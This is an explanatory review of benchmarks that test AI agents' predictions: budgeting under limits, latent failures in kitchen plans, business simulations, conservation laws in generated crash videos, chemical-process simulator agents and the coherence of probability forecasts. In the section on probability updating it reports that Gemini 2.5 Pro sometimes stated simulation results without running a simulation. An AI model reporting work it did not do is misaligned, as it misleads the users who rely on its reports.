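The researchers also gave the models each problem alone, with budgets of various sizes, and used the results to calculate which division of the shared budget would produce the most correct answers. This division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget, and tied in the other. Without tools, it produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers out of six.

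This comparison is harsh on the models because the best division depends on knowing in advance which problems a model can solve and how much of the budget each will use. An equal split, which needs no such knowledge, still beat at least three of the six main models with the 80% budget and no tools (three according to the paper's abstract, four according to its results section). But the equal split had an advantage, since it got credit for a problem if any of several separate attempts succeeded within that problem's share of the budget.

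The models' use of output shows how an early decision can make a later one impossible. Models without tools tended to use more output on the early problems, even though the problems came in random order. With the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, with either budget.

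Agents with a visible balance made similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that an agent missed but would have solved under the best division of the budget. With the 20% budget, four of the six models missed these problems mainly because they had used their actions on other problems. This explained 66% of GPT-5.5's misses and 95% of those by Hy-3, a model from Tencent. With the 80% budget, the most common cause for four models was giving up after partial progress, so these agents used too few actions on problems they could have solved. The agents may have misjudged how many actions each problem would need, but we can't tell because the benchmark doesn't collect such estimates.

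Requiring agents to try every problem once before returning to any of them helped in some subjects. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in programming from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, but lowered GLM-5.2's score in mathematics from 4.48 to 4.04.

### Kitchen plans that fail later

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (*SIMMER*, 2026) studied plans whose errors appear only after several successful steps. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to turn 100 recipes into sequences of simple actions, and ran each plan through software that tracks the state of a kitchen. No more than 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure, which doesn't stop any action but spoils the result or makes it unsafe. An example is preparing salad on a board that was just used to slice raw chicken.

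The researchers sort these latent failures into contamination, skipped steps that recipes take for granted (such as washing eggshells), and neglected clean-up (such as leaving the oven on). Depletion isn't one of the categories. The closest error is pouring from an empty container, which counts as an immediate failure because the software rejects the action at once.

That classification depends on when an error appears, which may be long after its cause. If a cook uses all the butter in step 3 and needs some in step 20, the failure appears in step 20, but the mistake was in step 3. The lamp shop's missed rent also appeared later than the mistake that caused it. SIMMER therefore doesn't measure how often models use up something they will need later, though its results are still relevant to how an agent might avoid doing so.

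When GPT-5.4 received feedback after every action through a common method called ReAct, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback showed only that each action had worked, just as the bank's confirmation on day 10 shows only that the lamp shop's payment for the second order has gone through.

Latent failures fell to 0.34 when a prompt made GPT-5.4 predict the effects of each action and check for hazards before choosing it. They were 1.13 with state tracking but no hazard check. An agent that manages cash probably needs both steps too. It would keep a running balance and compare it with the payments still to come.

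### What profit and survival reveal about predictions

If better predictions reliably led to better results, a tester could use profit as a rough measure of an agent's world model. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) tested this link by changing an agent's predictor while keeping the model that proposed its actions the same. The simulated park runs for 50 days in easy mode and 100 in medium mode, and the score is the park's final value as a percentage of what expert human players achieved.

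GPT-5 Nano, a small model, scored 0.29% in easy mode when it chose its actions without planning ahead. The researchers then had it compare five possible futures, each four steps long, and take the first action of the best one. Its score fell to 0.06% when a language model predicted the outcomes. With outcomes from the park's real simulator, the score rose from 0.29% to 0.96% in easy mode and from 0.44% to 1.60% in medium mode. The fall is less certain than the rise because scores varied a lot between runs.

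Accurate predictions helped, then, but even with them the agent reached less than 2% of the human score. It could look only four steps ahead, and it could choose only among futures that it had thought of. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 8.80% in easy mode and 4.44% in medium mode without any simulator. (The human score exaggerates the gap, because the players could retry the same park and share strategies.)

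Some models also clearly failed to plan a budget in medium mode, where players must pay for research before they can build better rides. Models other than GPT-5 researched an expensive roller coaster in 14 runs, and in 13 of them they never built it. They could afford the research, but it was wasted without the money to build the ride.

AutoVend shows that profit can be a poor measure of how well a model makes one kind of decision. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most money despite setting the worst prices. Shi and colleagues estimate that its pricing errors reduced profit by about 30 yuan per machine per day, compared with 1 to 4 yuan for the other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best prices and the least waste, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all days, and it ended with a third as much money as GPT-6.1 Sol.

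How a benchmark counts wealth can also hide mistakes. AutoVend values unexpired stock at its purchase price, so until they expired, Kimi K3's 2,158 unsold units counted as much as the cash it had paid for them. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money in the bank, so it would have valued them at zero.

A tester needs to know what the agent expected before it acted to separate prediction from luck and judgement. Suppose four agents each run the lamp shop and place the $300 order on day 10. Before ordering, each predicts the shop's cash on day 30.

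| Agent | Includes the rent? | Predicted cash | Residual | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | $400 | $0 | −$100 |
| B | yes | $50 | $150 | −$100 |
| C | yes | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| D | no | $400 | $0 | $100 |

Agent A forgot the rent. Agent B remembered it but made an arithmetic error. Of these mistakes, only B's can be caught by a consistency check on the agent's own figures. Agent C predicted the shortfall exactly and ordered anyway, perhaps hoping that the landlord would wait. Agent D made the same forecast as A but survived because a customer unexpectedly spent $200 in cash on day 29. On a survival score, D ranks first and the other three tie, although C had the best forecast.

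The log for each decision should therefore contain the agent's forecast, including the amount and date of every flow it expects and the lowest balance it predicts. It should also record what the agent had seen by then and when it last checked the accounts, so that a tester can distinguish a missing fact from a wrong conclusion. Afterwards the tester adds the true flows and balances. Where chance has a large effect, as it does on whether requests for money succeed in EnterpriseArena, the tester should also replay the same decisions several times with different random outcomes.

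EnterpriseArena already has much of this information. Its projection tool receives the agent's assumptions, and its ledger contains the true figures, but the score doesn't compare them. But requiring a forecast before every action could change the results, because predicting effects was part of the prompt that reduced GPT-5.4's failures in SIMMER. A tester should run some agents without the requirement to see how much difference it makes.

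## Conservation laws in predictions about the physical world

A system's total mass, momentum and energy change only if something crosses its boundary. A tester who knows these totals before a collision can therefore check the agent's predicted totals after it, with the same residual used for stocks and flows.

Mass is the simplest conserved quantity. Momentum is mass times velocity, and velocities in opposite directions have opposite signs, so two equal cars driving towards each other at the same speed have a total momentum of zero. Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is half the mass times the speed squared, and a crash turns much of it into other forms, such as heat and sound, or uses it to bend metal. A tester who sees only the motion can therefore apply only a one-sided check, like a resource limit, in which kinetic energy may decrease but may not increase unless something supplies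 it, such as an engine or a fall.

Conservation checks give false alarms when they leave out part of the system. A book pushed across a table soon stops because friction passes its momentum to the table and turns its energy into heat. This breaks no law, but a check that covers only the book would show a loss of both. The tester can include the table, or check a period so short that friction hardly matters. Volume also needs care, because no law conserves it. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, although its mass stays the same.

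### A collision that adds momentum

Suppose car A, which weighs 1,500 kg, drives at 20 metres per second into the back of car B, which weighs 1,000 kg and is standing still. The total momentum is 30,000 kg·m/s, all of it from car A, and the kinetic energy is 300 kilojoules (kJ). Here are three predictions for the moment after the impact:

| Speed of A | Speed of B | Total momentum | Kinetic energy | Result |
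|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 18 m/s | 30,000 | 210 kJ | possible |
| 12 m/s | 16 m/s | 34,000 | 236 kJ | adds 4,000 of momentum |
| 2 m/s | 27 m/s | 30,000 | 367.5 kJ | adds 67.5 kJ of energy |

The prediction of 12 and 16 m/s violates conservation of momentum, because it increases the total momentum by 13%. It is plausible in other respects, since car A slows down, car B is pushed forward, and some kinetic energy is lost, as it should be in a crash.

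With good grip, hard braking by both cars could remove about 4,900 kg·m/s of momentum in a quarter of a second, so friction with the road might explain a loss of 4,000. A gain of 4,000 in that time would require both cars to accelerate close to the limit of their tyres' grip just after crashing.

The masses matter as much as the speeds. If car B weighed 750 kg instead of 1,000 kg, the speeds of 12 and 16 m/s would conserve momentum exactly. A tester guessing a car's weight from a picture could easily make an error of this size.

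As with the shop's closing position, many wrong predictions also pass. Any prediction that car A ends at a speed from 4 to 12 m/s, with car B at the matching speed from 24 down to 12 m/s, would pass both checks. The actual outcome depends on how the cars crumple.

### Three kinds of system

A language model can produce numerical predictions like those in the table. A video generator draws the crash frame by frame without specifying a mass or speed. An agent that uses engineering software doesn't need to predict the outcome itself, because it describes the situation to a simulator, which solves the equations.

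A failure in one kind of system does not imply a failure in the others. A physically impossible crash in a generated video is no evidence about whether a language model can add up momentum, and a language model that gets the sum wrong may still set up a simulator correctly. Most of the recent tests concern video generators, which developers have proposed as simulators for robots, including robots that choose actions by comparing predicted futures.

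### Measuring motion in generated frames

To check a video, a tester first has to extract quantities from it. Tracking software can follow a ball from frame to frame, but it measures speed in pixels per frame. Converting that to metres per second requires the distance each pixel represents and the time between frames, and neither is reliable in a generated scene. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) found that generators tend to stretch an event to fill the clip. The same scene had an apparent gravity 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in a three-second clip than in an eight-second one.

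Ratios avoid much of this problem. If someone throws a ball at 45° and it lands at the height it started from, its maximum height above that level should be a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. Both lengths can be measured in pixels because the unknown scale cancels. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses many ratios of this kind. A video in uniform slow motion can pass such a test, which is sensible if the aim is to test physical laws rather than playback speed.

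The scale cancels only if it stays the same throughout the video. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a falling ball that drifts away from the camera. If the ball is 10% further from the camera at the first measurement than it was at release, and 20% further at the second, a true ratio of 4 between the two distances fallen appears as 3.67. The paper's method estimates the drift and corrects for it, which lowered the average error in relative distance from 12.5% to 4.6% on recordings of real balls.

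### Car crashes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test momentum and energy directly in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, gives a video generator the first frame of a crash and a description of the impact. Software then tracks the two cars in the generated video, estimates their distance from the camera, subtracts the camera's motion and finds the first moment of contact. It compares the cars' motion over the quarter second before and after contact. The cars' masses come from the simulator that produced the scene or, for real crashes, from the type of vehicle.

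The momentum residual is the change in total momentum divided by the sum of the cars' separate momenta before the crash. For the prediction of 12 and 16 m/s, it would be 4,000 / 30,000, or about 0.13. The energy score is the proportional gain in kinetic energy, capped at 1, and is zero if kinetic energy falls. Chen and colleagues tested five open models on 344 scenes and three commercial models on 116.

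| Videos | Momentum residual | Gain in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reference crashes, real and simulated | 0.31 | 0.25 |

These averages include clips in which the generated cars never touch, which receive a fixed score of 1.0 on both measures, so a high average doesn't necessarily mean that most of the momentum appeared from nowhere or vanished. A model that missed the collision in half of its clips and produced crashes as good as the reference crashes in the rest would average about 0.65 and 0.63, close to the averages of Cosmos-Predict2-14B. CrashTwin is therefore strong evidence that generators often fail to produce the crash they were asked for, and weaker evidence that the crashes they do produce break conservation laws.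 Some of those crashes clearly do break them, such as one in a Veo 3.1 video where two vehicles almost stop at the impact and then speed up again.

Measurement error is the other rival explanation, and the reference crashes show its size. Real crashes obey the laws of physics, so their residual should be near zero apart from friction. Chen and colleagues also measured one set of simulated crashes both from the simulator's own data and from video. The simulator's data gave an average momentum residual of 0.08 and no energy gain, while the video gave a residual of 0.27 and an apparent energy gain of 0.21. The software misjudged each car's speed by about 4 m/s on average, when the cars approached at only 7 to 14 m/s, so a score for a single clip means little.

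Chen and colleagues argue that such errors can't explain the main differences between models, because the uncertainty in a model's average residual is about 0.04 and the typical gap between models is 0.10. This covers only random errors, so the software might still track some models' videos worse than others, for example because the cars change shape. Friction matters less. Subtracting the largest push the road could have given the tyres lowered the best model's residual from 0.68 to 0.57 and swapped only two nearly tied models in the ranking.

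After Chen and colleagues trained Cosmos-Predict2-2B further on crash videos, its momentum residual fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Some of this improvement may come from cars that now collide when they should.

### Pairs of objects

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compares two objects in the same video, so it doesn't need their masses or speeds. For example, two blocks of the same material but different mass should take the same time to slide down identical ramps, because mass doesn't affect how fast they slide. If one takes two seconds and the other three, the score is 1 − (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.8. The benchmark has 529 scenes based on real recordings and covers eight phenomena, including bouncing, pendulums and springs. Most of these test laws of motion rather than conserved totals.

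Wan2.2-14B had the highest overall score of the six generators, 0.42, followed by two Google models, Omni with 0.41 and Veo 3.1 with 0.38. However, all six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of visual quality. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the low overall scores, because real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same tests.

But a low score doesn't always mean the amounts are wrong, because a video scores zero if an object fails to move in roughly the right direction. Cosmos-2.5-2B averaged 0.08 on the ramp test. If that came only from bad timing, one block would typically take about 25 times as long as the other. More likely, most of its videos scored zero. In one published example, neither block moves.

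In the momentum test, balls roll down a ramp from different heights and hit identical blocks, and the ball from higher up should push its block further. The score is the share of scenes where the blocks end up in the right order, so this test also doesn't check whether momentum is conserved. No video generator scored above 7.4%. Moving the blocks by random distances would give the right order about half the time, so most of the videos must have failed before the distances could be compared. In some, the balls jumped onto the blocks.

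### Droplets, ice and connected tubes

Gao and colleagues cover more of physics. They gave eight video generators 40 tasks and had each model make four videos per task, 1,280 in total. The physics score makes up 85% of the overall score, but it counts only if a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) judges the video coherent enough. Seedance-2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100, MiniMax-H3 second with 54.9, and CogVideoX1.5-5B last with 18.8.

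Several tasks check a conserved quantity. In one, a ball hits a stationary ball of equal mass. Because the masses cancel, the two balls' speeds after the collision should add up to the first ball's speed before it, and an error of 10% earns half marks. MiniMax-H3 had the best physics score on this task, 13 out of 100, which is what a video would get if its momentum were off by 67%. Some of the videos may have had smaller errors, because a quantity that the software can't measure also scores zero. Gao and colleagues don't count those zeros as measured violations.

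In another task, two water droplets merge. A droplet's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so droplets with radii of 3 and 4 mm should form one with a radius of about 4.5 mm. A droplet with a radius of 5 mm would contain 37% more water than the original two combined, though it might look right. The best overall score on this task was 62.

The models differed most on melting ice. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so when it melts in fresh water, the water level should be the same afterward. Seedance-2.5 scored 95.6, and no other model scored above 15.

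High scores also need careful interpretation. All eight models scored at least 93 on a task in which liquid settles in two connected tubes, but the tolerance is wide. A difference in level of a tenth of the picture's height still earns about 91% of the marks for that measurement. In another task, water freezes and should expand by 9%. Under the published formulas, a prediction in which the ice didn't expand at all would score about 96 out of 100 for physics. As with the copy baseline, predicting no change scores well because the true change is small.

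To validate their measurements, Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 animations drawn to obey the laws, which scored 97.5 on average. This shows that the software gives high scores to correct, cleanly drawn videos, but it might not give low scores to incorrect ones, particularly on the freezing task.

Connected tubes also illustrate the difference between a law of equilibrium and a conservation law. Suppose one tube has a cross-section of 1 cm² and liquid up to 20 cm, and the other has 3 cm² and liquid up to 8 cm. Together they hold 44 cm³, so after someone opens a valve between them, both levels should settle at 11 cm. A prediction that both settle at 14 cm satisfies the law of equilibrium, but it violates conservation of volume because it adds 12 cm³ of liquid. Gao and colleagues compare only the final levels, while Cui and colleagues also use the volume equation.

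### Direction and amount in the same scenes

PhysQ2QBench's main advantage is that it tests direction and amount on the same scenes. If the scenes differed, a low score for amounts might only mean that those scenes were harder. Cui and colleagues check whether the expected event happens, whether it changes in the right direction when the starting conditions change, and whether two objects in one video respond in the right order. They then measure ratios, both for one object over time and between two objects. The benchmark has 594 inputs and 23 tasks, and they tested eight generators on it.

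The two commercial models, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, averaged 0.69 for responding to changes and 0.67 for order, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the six open models. On amounts, the commercial models averaged 0.76 for one object over time and 0.67 between objects. Scores were lower between objects than for one object over time in 42 of 48 combinations of model and area of physics.

These scores for amounts are easy to overrate. The score for a ratio is the smaller of the observed and expected ratios divided by the larger. If one pendulum's period should be twice another's, a generator that gives both the same period still scores 0.5.

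The commercial models did tend to make that mistake. In about three quarters of their videos, two objects in the same scene behaved more alike than they should have. Cui and colleagues measured the fraction of the expected contrast that remained, on a logarithmic scale, and found medians of 0.33 for Seedance 2.5 and 0.17 for MiniMax-H3. For two pendulums whose periods should differ by a factor of 2, these medians would mean a factor of about 1.26 for Seedance and 1.12 for MiniMax. The longer pendulum would still swing more slowly, so both models would pass a check that tested only the direction of the difference.

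### Balls that climb too high

Li and colleagues' energy check needs almost no measurement. A ball released on a track can't climb higher than its starting point, because it would need more energy than it had, and friction only lowers the limit. The researchers drew tracks with a hump taller than the release height and asked nine generators to show the ball moving "under gravity", without saying what should happen. The balls crossed 43 of the 49 humps.

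This is the clearest violation among these tests because it doesn't depend on mass, speed, frame rate or clip length, and a tester only has to see whether the ball gets over. MiniMax-H3, which did well in both *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* and PhysQ2QBench, sent the ball over all six of its humps. The sample is small, but it shows that a good average score over many phenomena doesn't guarantee that a generator obeys a particular limit.

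The wording of the prompt matters too. In other scenes, balls bounced off paddles above a tray. When the prompt said that the ball comes to rest in the tray, six of seven models generated videos in which it arrived there 98% to 100% of the time. With a neutral prompt, arrivals fell by 33 to 96 percentage points. A generator can therefore produce the right outcome because the tester named it. If a robot's planner includes the intended result in its prompt, the video may show that result whether or not the action would achieve it.

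### Language and vision-language models

Predictions in words and numbers are easier to check because they require no tracking software. But tests of vision-language models have mostly asked for a choice or a verdict rather than such predictions.

The oldest of these tests comes from child psychology. Jean Piaget poured water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asked children whether the amount had changed. Young children often say the tall glass has more. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo et al., 2024) adapted such tasks for vision-language models. The models tested, which are now old, generally recognised that a transformation such as pouring leaves the amount unchanged, but they tended to fail simpler questions about number and length in which nothing was transformed. One possible reason is that Piaget's tasks are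 famous, so the models may have learned the answers from text.

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with multiple-choice questions about balance, levers and inertia. GPT-5 got 70% right on balance, 76% on levers and 78% on inertia. Judging by these percentages, each topic probably had only about 40 questions, so small differences mean little. The questions don't involve conserved totals, so there is no residual to calculate.

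Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether models can recognise when a video breaks a physical law. They mixed correct videos with simulated ones that broke a law and asked the models to pass or fail each one. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, where guessing would be right about half the time. On the momentum videos, no model did better than 56%. However, the researchers used vague prompts, and for the collisions they just told the model to check the physics, especially how far the blocks travelled. A model that knew the law could also fail because it misjudged the distances.

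Models have done much better when the question is specific. Cui and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge whether stated conditions held in a video, for example that one object arrives before another. Its score matched the reference exactly for 95.3% of videos. The model is newer and the questions are narrower, so we can't tell which made the difference. For an agent, a list of specific conditions is probably a better check than a general question about whether the physics looks right.

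None of these tests has a model predict the velocities after a collision and then checks whether total momentum is conserved. Such a test would be easy to run, and it would be better evidence of what a language model can predict than any result for a video generator.

### Agents that call engineering software

Chemical engineers have long used simulators to calculate what flows through a plant. *Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at the chemical company BASF that work with its in-house simulator, Chemasim. One agent designs the process. It has tools for thermodynamic calculations and can write Python scripts for other calculations, which could include mass balances. It passes a plan for each piece of equipment to the other agent, which writes the simulator's input files, runs the simulation and corrects the files when it gets an error.

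One of the published input files shows why it helps to have software solve the balances. A distillation column receives 50,000 kg an hour of a mixture that is 82% methanol and 18% water, so 41,000 kg of methanol and 9,000 kg of water. Suppose an agent predicts the following without a simulator:

| Stream | Total, kg/h | Methanol, kg/h | Water, kg/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 50,000 | 41,000 | 9,000 |
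| Top product, 99% methanol | 41,000 | 40,590 | 410 |
| Bottom product, 0.01% methanol | 9,000 | 1 | 8,999 |
| Residual | 0 | −409 | +409 |

The totals agree and both purities are reasonable targets, but the outputs contain 409 kg less methanol per hour than the inputs, and 409 kg more water. A check on total mass would miss this error, just as a check on the shop's total stock would miss units that the agent had put in the wrong place.

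Chemasim doesn't let the user fix all of these numbers at once. A column like this has two free choices, and in the published example the two purities replace the earlier settings, including the bottom flow of 9,000 kg. The balances then give a bottom flow of about 8,587 kg. Schäfer and colleagues report that recent models understand that fixing one quantity means freeing another. They also found that Claude models from version 4.5 and GPT models from version 5.2 usually wrote valid input for a piece of equipment on the first attempt, while older models often made serious errors.

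A prediction must account for energy separately from mass. In another published example, a mixer combines 100 kg an hour each of water and ethanol at 25°C and heats them to 95°C, at which point the mixture is entirely vapour. A prediction of 200 kg an hour in and 200 kg an hour out balances in mass, but the outcome is impossible unless something also supplies the heat.

A solved simulation satisfies the balances for the plant the agent described, which may not be the plant the engineer wanted. If the agent enters a feed of 5,000 kg instead of 50,000 kg, or forgets a side stream, the simulator's results will still balance. In the two-agent design, a tester can catch some of these errors by comparing the flows in the first agent's plan with those in the simulator's output. The comparison will not reveal an error if both agents misread the original request in the same way.

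## Probabilities and choices that contradict one another

An agent often can't know what an action will lead to. The lamp shop's cash on day 30 depends on when the hotel pays, so the best the agent can do may be to give a probability, such as a 30% chance that the shop misses its rent. One outcome can't refute that number, since the shop may miss its rent or pay it, and 30% is compatible with both. But a tester can also ask for the probabilities of related outcomes, which must fit together:

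- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- If a list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities must also add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely than something it implies. The shop can't be likelier to end up $100 short than to end up short at all.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a single test covers all of these rules. The test treats each probability as a price, so a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. He proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution agrees with all of them, if and only if a bettor can't combine such trades into a Dutch book, a set of trades that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

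If the probabilities come from one distribution, every ticket costs exactly what it pays on average, so any set of trades breaks even on average and can't win in every case. The theorem also guarantees that if the probabilities don't fit together, some set of trades wins in every case. A tester can therefore find any contradiction by searching through all possible trades.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the result of that search as their measure of incoherence:

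guaranteed profit = max over bets *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes *b*ᵢ on event *i*, and a negative stake is a bet against it. The inner part finds the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the outer part finds the bets that make that worst outcome as good as possible. The total stake is limited because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

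In the worked example, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add to only 0.7833.

With $100 tickets, a bettor buys the first two for $40.00 and $38.33 and sells the third for $81.67, which leaves $3.34. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays the $100 that the bettor owes on the ticket sold. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the $3.34 either way. The three tickets have a total stake of $300, so the profit is $0.01113 per dollar staked.

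The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by 0.01113 would make them coherent, and no set of smaller changes would. In general, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest limit we can put on the change to each probability and still make the forecasts coherent.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) even uses bounded Dutch books to define understanding. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

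### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each, which gave them 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, a model received the stock's returns over the previous 60 days. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "below −1 or above 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked.

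They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The last column below shows the score of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 models | Highest of 15 models | Always 50% |
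|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | 0.002067 | 0.1994 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 0.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, had the lowest guaranteed profit and Mistral Small 3.2 the highest. A profit of 0.1994 means that, on average, at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points before they could all be right. Even GPT-OSS-120B's profit was about 40 times what rounding could produce. On six of the 100 stock-days, its profit was at least 1% of the stake.

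Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Coherence varied about a hundredfold, while accuracy hardly varied, partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the exact curve would have a Brier score of about 0.205. Coherence therefore separated the models better, with statistically clear differences in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 for accuracy.

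The ranking doesn't measure the models' general ability to reason about probability, because the test covers only stock returns. Each model also ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some may have reasoned much longer than others. Some of the newer models may have been trained on data that includes the actual returns, which would improve their Brier scores.

Incoherence increased when the questions were linked. Adding questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall, raised the profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024. More questions give a bettor more opportunities, so the researchers also compared sets with the same number of questions. Answers were still less coherent on the sets with tighter logical links.

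### Irrelevant details and separate conversations

Details of the prompt strongly affected how consistent the forecasts were. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking for the forecast. Some notes raised the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person's gut put the probability at around 70% and from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." Notes about having had coffee and about a phone battery at 70% also had a statistically significant effect.

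A sensible forecaster might take the optimism as weak evidence that the stock will rise, and would then raise the probability of a rise and lower the probability of a fall by the same amount, which keeps the forecasts coherent. The gut-feeling result may have occurred because the model moved every answer towards 70%, whichever event the question was about.

Adding a news headline about the company made the forecasts less coherent, as did instructing the model to start from the frequencies of past returns. But giving the model those frequencies already calculated made the forecasts more coherent.

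Chance explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, and averaging its answers reduced the incoherence only modestly. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level of rounding error.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and other current events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, for almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction. Within a single chat, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

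So these models can apply the rules when the related questions appear together. A test in one prompt shows whether a model can make its numbers consistent, much as an agent can make a balance sheet balance by deriving equity from the other entries. To find out whether the numbers are consistent without such adjustment, evaluators have to ask the questions in separate sessions. This matters for an agent that forecasts its costs in one session and its sales in another, because neither session would reveal a contradiction between the two forecasts.

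Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise probabilities when they receive new evidence. Without reasoning, models soon drifted far from the correct probabilities, but the best of them computed these almost exactly in simple cases when they used reasoning. In harder cases that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results without running one, but it came close to the correct probabilities when it could execute code.

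### Writing related questions automatically

The events in the stock test have known logical relations because the researchers built them from four ranges. Questions about the news don't come with such relations, so someone has to write related ones. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had language models write others from news articles. GPT-4o then turned each question into related ones, for example by negating it, paraphrasing it or joining it to a second question with "and" or "or".

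Joining questions at random would produce absurd ones, such as SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The researchers therefore had a language model score how relevant the two questions were to each other, and used the pairs with the highest scores. They used another model call to reject sets in which the questions didn't have the intended relation. For example, a "negation" with a slightly different deadline from the original question isn't its opposite, so the check would wrongly report a contradiction.

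The forecaster answered each question separately, and the researchers applied ten checks to the answers. Their measure also comes from betting, but it uses a type of market in which errors close to 0% or 100% count more. For example, 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite add up to 110%, and 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both pairs are off by ten points, but the second scores more than five times as badly. This weighting makes sense if the event is a fire in the warehouse, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters far more to an insurer than the difference between 50% and 60%.

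The researchers counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving a 50% probability to an event and 60% to its opposite. On the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks.

### Consistency and later accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. Each correlation below is between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score, so a positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

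| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tracked forecasting accuracy best. It requires the probability of two events both occurring to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Negation, the most obvious check, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. The researchers tested only 12 to 14 forecasters, many of them the same model with a different prompt, so individual correlations are uncertain. Better models may also simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

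If consistency caused accuracy, making forecasts consistent should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this by replacing GPT-4o mini's contradictory forecasts with the consistent ones that a bettor would use against them. The new forecasts did better on the check used to produce them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

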